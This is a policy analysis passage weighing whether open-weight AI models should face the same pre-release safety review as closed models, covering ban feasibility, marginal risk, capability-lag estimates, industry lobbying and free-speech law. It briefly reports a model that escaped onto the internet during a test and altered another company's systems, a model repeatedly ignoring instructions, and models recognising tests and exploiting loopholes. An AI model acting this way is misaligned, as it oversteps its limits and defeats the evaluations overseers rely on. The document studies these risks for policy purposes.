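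Procurement rules can change the behaviour of companies that never sell to the government directly, because their customers may sell to it. Zhou expects some firms that serve federal agencies or regulated industries to cut their use of Chinese models as a precaution. Acting early also saves money. Removing Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks has cost more than twice the $1.9 billion that Congress first set aside, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing network equipment, as DoorDash told the House committees. Procurement rules won't affect thieves, however, because they don't bid for federal contracts.

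### What a ban could achieve

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that governments should ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through platforms and cloud providers. Users would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company like Amazon, and American law applies to both. A banned model would end up on the dark web alongside stolen credit cards, and ordinary companies and users would avoid it there. MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals ignore those laws.

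He quotes the opposite view from the writer Tony Peng, who says people around the world share published weights "in minutes". On this view, a US ban would stop American companies and researchers but not criminals abroad, who would still download the model.

Peng's timing is right for small models. A home user can download a 7-billion-parameter model in about five minutes, but Kimi K3 takes more than a day and needs somewhere to store the file. Even so, a government has no realistic chance to act after publication, because data centres have much faster connections and a few saved copies are enough to supply everyone else. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Someone put it on a file-sharing network within about a week, and Meta's takedown requests to other sites could not undo the leak. MacCarthy's claim that bad actors would need a platform or a large cloud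 company is therefore too strong, especially for models that fit on a laptop.

The two sides are partly arguing about different aims. A ban meant to reduce casual use could work reasonably well. Large companies would comply, as app stores did with TikTok, and many individuals wouldn't bother to search for a banned file when a lawful model was easy to get. The removals at Civitai suggest that a determined minority would keep the model in circulation. For harms that many unskilled people cause, such as sexual deepfakes of classmates, deterring most people may still prevent a great deal of harm.

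A ban would do much less to stop a capable adversary. A foreign intelligence service has its own data centres and can save a copy of every model the day it appears. A professional criminal group can pay for hardware or a reseller. A ban might slow such attackers somewhat and raise their costs, but it would give them an advantage over defenders who obeyed it and gave up the model. It might do more against a lone attacker who needs a very large model but has little money and so depends on rented chips.

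MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies and customers are the main difficulty and proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical risks. He suggests requiring open and closed models to pass the same safety checks to enter the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI, where they could discuss this, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. Together they have authority over the developers of most leading open-weight models, and could order them to hold back a dangerous model before anyone else had a copy. They would first have to agree on which models are dangerous, and China's October draft gives automatic licences to the kind of release MacCarthy wants to stop.

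## Whether open-weight models should be brought under the same rules

MacCarthy and his critics disagree about whether the danger justifies a ban, as well as about whether a ban would work. The argument for holding open-weight models to the same rules as closed ones has four premises:

1. Open-weight models can do serious harm.
2. They add to the harm that is already possible without them.
3. Rules would reduce that added harm.
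4. The cost of the rules is acceptable.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. In practice, "the same rules" mostly means the same review before release, because nobody can apply a hosted model's post-release controls to downloaded copies.

### Whether open-weight models can do serious harm

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes some time before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws they repaired, then built attacks on browsers that still had them. It compromised six recent Firefox releases, and producing an attack took only about $1,000 of computing. Someone who just opened the attacker's web page could have lost their files and saved passwords.

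This was a controlled experiment, and a real attacker would also have to bring people to the page. Evidence of actual harm is thinner. In April 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published that model's weights. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

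A wave of reports of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and is no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. His publication, Interconnects AI, signed the industry's letter defending open-weight models, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the October reports are also hard to interpret, because each one means somebody found a flaw and disclosed it, which is what defenders are supposed to do. The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches did use open-weight models, but probably reached the main one through a reseller.

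In biology, the evidence comes almost entirely from tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model gave instructions, but this doesn't show that they would have worked.

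Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety while the models keep improving. The first premise is well supported if it means these models can help with serious attacks. There is much less evidence that private copies have already caused large-scale harm.

### How much they add to existing risks

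A model can be dangerous without making the world more dangerous, if criminals can already do the same things in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore discusses marginal risk, the amount by which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. As a formula,

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the model − risk if it does not.

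The marginal risk of a new open-weight model depends on what people could do without it. A fraudster who wants convincing messages could write them by hand, use a hosted model or download an older open-weight one. If the older model writes them just as well, the new one adds almost no risk. But if the only capable alternative is a hosted model that refuses such requests and whose provider closes the accounts of people who keep trying, the new model could add a great deal, even if it is less capable than the hosted one. Better safeguards on hosted models therefore increase the marginal risk of open-weight ones.

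Comparing each release only with its predecessors also hides gradual change. Suppose each of ten releases raises the expected number of successful attacks by 5% over the previous level. Each increase looks small, but together they raise the number by about 63%, since 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation. A reviewer could detect it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2024.

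Nobody has measured marginal risk well. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with existing tools, and Casper and colleagues call the added risk of open-weight models unclear. Researchers have much better figures for how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

### How far they trail closed models

AISI published its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in July 2026. Its testers gave the models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. The testers also had the models attack simulated company networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence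 because it has few such networks. It had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a lag of six to seven months on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). This lag is longer than the one AISI found, but much of the difference arises because Mantell and Stewart counted back from October, while AISI counted back from each model's release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the same scores imply a lag of roughly four to six months at release. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

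Other estimates cover general ability. Epoch AI put open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It found that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so at any time they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can.

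Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a public closed model first matched its score on a single index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

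| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Combined cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Combined index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | One index of general ability | 93 days |

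The estimates agree fairly well, but it is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not believe this, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On that day, Raschka's index still showed a lag of three months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using one set of benchmarks for the whole period, because once all the leading models score near the top of an old test, they look equally good even if they aren't.

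When models improve quickly, even a short lag can mean a large gap in ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 fell far behind frontier US models at developing exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once. That was the best result the security company Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 also trailed the leading closed models. All these figures leave out models that companies keep in-house, so the lag behind the most capable models in existence is probably longer.

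### What the lag gives defenders

The lag gives defenders with access to a closed model a few months to search their own software for flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. But the fixes also have to reach users. Ament and colleagues' experiment shows that attackers can even use a published fix to find the flaw in any copy that hasn't been updated. A four-month lag helps little if a hospital takes six months to install an update. The lag also helps only the organisations to which the closed developer chooses to give access.

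The lag therefore only partly supports the second premise. Open-weight models usually offer abilities that other models had some months earlier, but make them available without restrictions. The added harm depends on how well defenders have used those months.

### Whether a review would reduce the harm

A common objection to reviewing open-weight models is that testing their safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safety features of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out.

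The first reply is fairly weak. A company that fine-tunes a closed model for customers on its own servers can watch what those customers do and stop them, and distillation produces a different model, usually a less capable one. The second reply is better, since most users will never remove a safeguard, and it will still affect how the model behaves for them.

MacCarthy's best example is an accident. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because Irregular, which ran the test, had misconfigured it. The model then altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously. This kind of accident can happen without anyone removing a model's safeguards. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which suggests a similar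 problem.

The objection also assumes that a review would test the safeguards. A reviewer could instead test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to decide whether the developer should publish it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar test of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on biological, chemical and cyber tasks. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling for problems such as sabotage and harmful conversations with vulnerable users. Thinking Machines concluded that the models added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and published them.

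A review of this kind makes sense only if a bad result can stop the release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes a mandatory review for any laboratory releasing frontier models in the United States, with an independent evaluation of whether each model is safe to release. The idea predates the current administration. In 2024 the NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights become widely available.

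Current tests may not be good enough to decide whether a model should be withheld. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* concludes that withholding a model takes more confidence in evaluations than current methods justify. Tse and colleagues report that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. AISI thinks it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from them. A reviewer can correct such a mistake later if the model is hosted, but not once its weights are published, which is a reason to be more careful with open-weight models rather than exempt them.

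National jurisdiction limits the benefits of pre-release review more than poor tests do. If American reviewers stop an American release but a comparable Chinese model appears a month later, the review has delayed access to those capabilities by a month. Review could achieve much more if the American model were well ahead of every other open-weight model, or if China applied a similar test.

### What the industry letter says, and who signed it

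In July 2026 about 270 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open-weight models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and let customers avoid depending on a single supplier. They also consider openness good for security because many people can look for faults.

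The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", and want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". That standard conflicts with a strict review before release, which is meant to act before anyone has demonstrated a harm.

Many signatories earn more if people use open-weight models:

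- Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to those who run them.
- Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing power.
- Hugging Face, Together AI and Fireworks host the models.
- Meta, Mistral and Reflection develop them.
- DoorDash, which the House committees investigated, saves money by using them.

OpenAI and Google also signed. Both mainly sell access to closed models, but they have published open-weight models too. Anthropic, whose closed models compete with open-weight ones, is not on the list. Both sides have commercial interests, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them.

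MacCarthy thinks the industry campaign, which he says Nvidia and a new trade group led, helped keep open-weight models out of the federal review. He agrees with the signatories that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he doesn't think this justifies exempting the models from the duty to reduce risks.

### Competition, research, security and independence

Open-weight models can be much cheaper to use than closed ones. AISI estimated from the developers' advertised prices that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both always solved, though real costs may differ. Brookings warns that if a few closed developers dominated American AI, they could shape the rules to keep out new competitors. A mandatory review could help them keep competitors out, since a large company can afford months of testing more easily than a start-up can. Legislators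 could reduce this burden by requiring reviews only for models near the frontier and paying for the tests with public money.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, makes the opposite economic argument. He calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, a claim that Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes. Cloutier and colleagues describe a similar fear among investors, but they also put Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. Cheap competition had evidently not stopped a closed developer from growing. Even if Ball is right, people who want AI to develop more slowly would count the reduced investment as a benefit.

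Open weights let researchers run experiments that they can't run through a chat interface. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes keeping some of this benefit by requiring each leading laboratory to publish a much smaller model, trained on similar data and with similar aims, after a set delay. Researchers could study the small model and apply the results to the large one, provided that findings carry over between sizes. The proposal would not help a company that needs a capable model on its own servers.

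Security workers also need models that don't refuse to analyse attacks, as Hugging Face found in July. Thinking Machines adds that the winning team in a US government competition fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. A closed developer can give vetted defenders similar access, but it then decides who counts as a defender. A small firm in a country without close ties to the developer may never get access.

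The argument from national independence has two forms. For most countries, a downloaded model protects against the kind of loss of access that Anthropic's foreign customers experienced in June 2026. Mozilla also cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Americans who make the argument are more concerned about influence. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if the United States gave up on open-weight models, other countries would use Chinese ones with weaker safeguards. Hedlin also thinks China would more readily accept joint safety standards if the United States had comparable models that the standards would restrict.

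These are good arguments against banning open-weight models, but weaker ones against reviewing the few most capable. A Māori speech model would be far below any sensible threshold, and nearly all research uses older or smaller models. The burden of a review depends mostly on how many models it covers, how long it takes and how often it wrongly stops a safe one.

### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a review that could stop publication might also violate the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning rules that require official permission to publish.

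Lawyers disagree about whether a file of weights is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, partly because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. People do not read weights to learn their author's ideas, and Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code because they work mainly as instructions for a machine.

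An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues that the First Amendment should protect language models as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. The government would then have to show that a restriction was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies instead on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. His argument is about what models write, not about the weights, but a ban on a model would also prevent people from reading what it writes. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* questions whether a chatbot's answers are one person's communication to another, but accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional.

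Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they still class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. Legislators would therefore be wise to design a review that could survive if courts decided that weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a judge. A review with a 30-day limit, published criteria and a right of appeal would be much more likely to survive than a compulsory version of the present secret framework.

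### Proposals between a ban and an exemption

Staged release would widen access to a model in steps. In Thinking Machines' version, a developer might first let a small group of defenders use the model on its servers, then offer monitored access to the public, and finally publish the weights. The developer could also let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights. At each stage the developer looks for misuse, gives others time to repair their systems, and can still halt the release. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, so it would profit from one of the stages it recommends.

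The company admits that it has not worked out what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage. A developer whose model is ahead of all other open-weight models can give defenders useful time by delaying release, but delay achieves little if equally capable weights are already public.

Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, who could publish advanced weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. More capable models would face stricter conditions. Tse and colleagues would similarly increase scrutiny as a model approaches the capabilities of the best closed models, with the most intensive testing and an outside audit for any that exceeds them. Both approaches would leave most open-weight models alone. But safety is hard to prove, and if reviewers demanded too much evidence, the condition would amount to a ban on the most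 capable open-weight models.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving developers legal protection in exchange for releasing tested open-weight models. Leading laboratories want a safe harbour that would let them cooperate on security threats without breaking competition law. Those that claimed it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. This would produce more American open-weight models, but it would not bind a developer that has no use for the protection, such as a laboratory in China.

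Legislators could also create a liability safe harbour, so that a developer who met set testing standards could not be sued for negligence over later misuse. This would remove developers' incentive to avoid looking for dangers, but it would also leave some victims with nobody to claim from unless the law provided a compensation fund.

Hedlin proposes paying developers instead of regulating them more. The federal government would promise a fixed sum totaling tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories that deliver open-weight models meeting set performance and safety standards.

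### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Investigators could record how often attackers use open-weight models, and whether a hosted model would have refused the same requests. Software makers could measure how many users install a fix before a comparable open-weight model appears. Researchers could check whether tests of stripped models predict what people later do with them. In her newsletter, the law professor Nita Farahany summarises another expert's proposal to collect reports of AI harms the way drug regulators collect reports of side effects. Such a system would help most with the first two premises, though it would miss harms that nobody traced to a model.

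Other disputes would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose all sides agreed that publishing a model carried a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack and would certainly save businesses billions of dollars. Some would still publish it and others wouldn't, because people weigh rare disasters against ordinary benefits differently. According to the expert whom Farahany cites, people who worry most about biased models tend to favour openness so that researchers can examine the weights, while those who fear catastrophe tend to favour closed models.

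People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The signatories of the industry letter want evidence of harm before the government restricts a model, while Özcan and colleagues want evidence of safety before a developer publishes one. When the evidence is poor, this choice largely decides whether a model is restricted. The choice also reflects whom people trust, since a review gives officials power over what people may publish, and without one the decision is left to companies that profit from the release.
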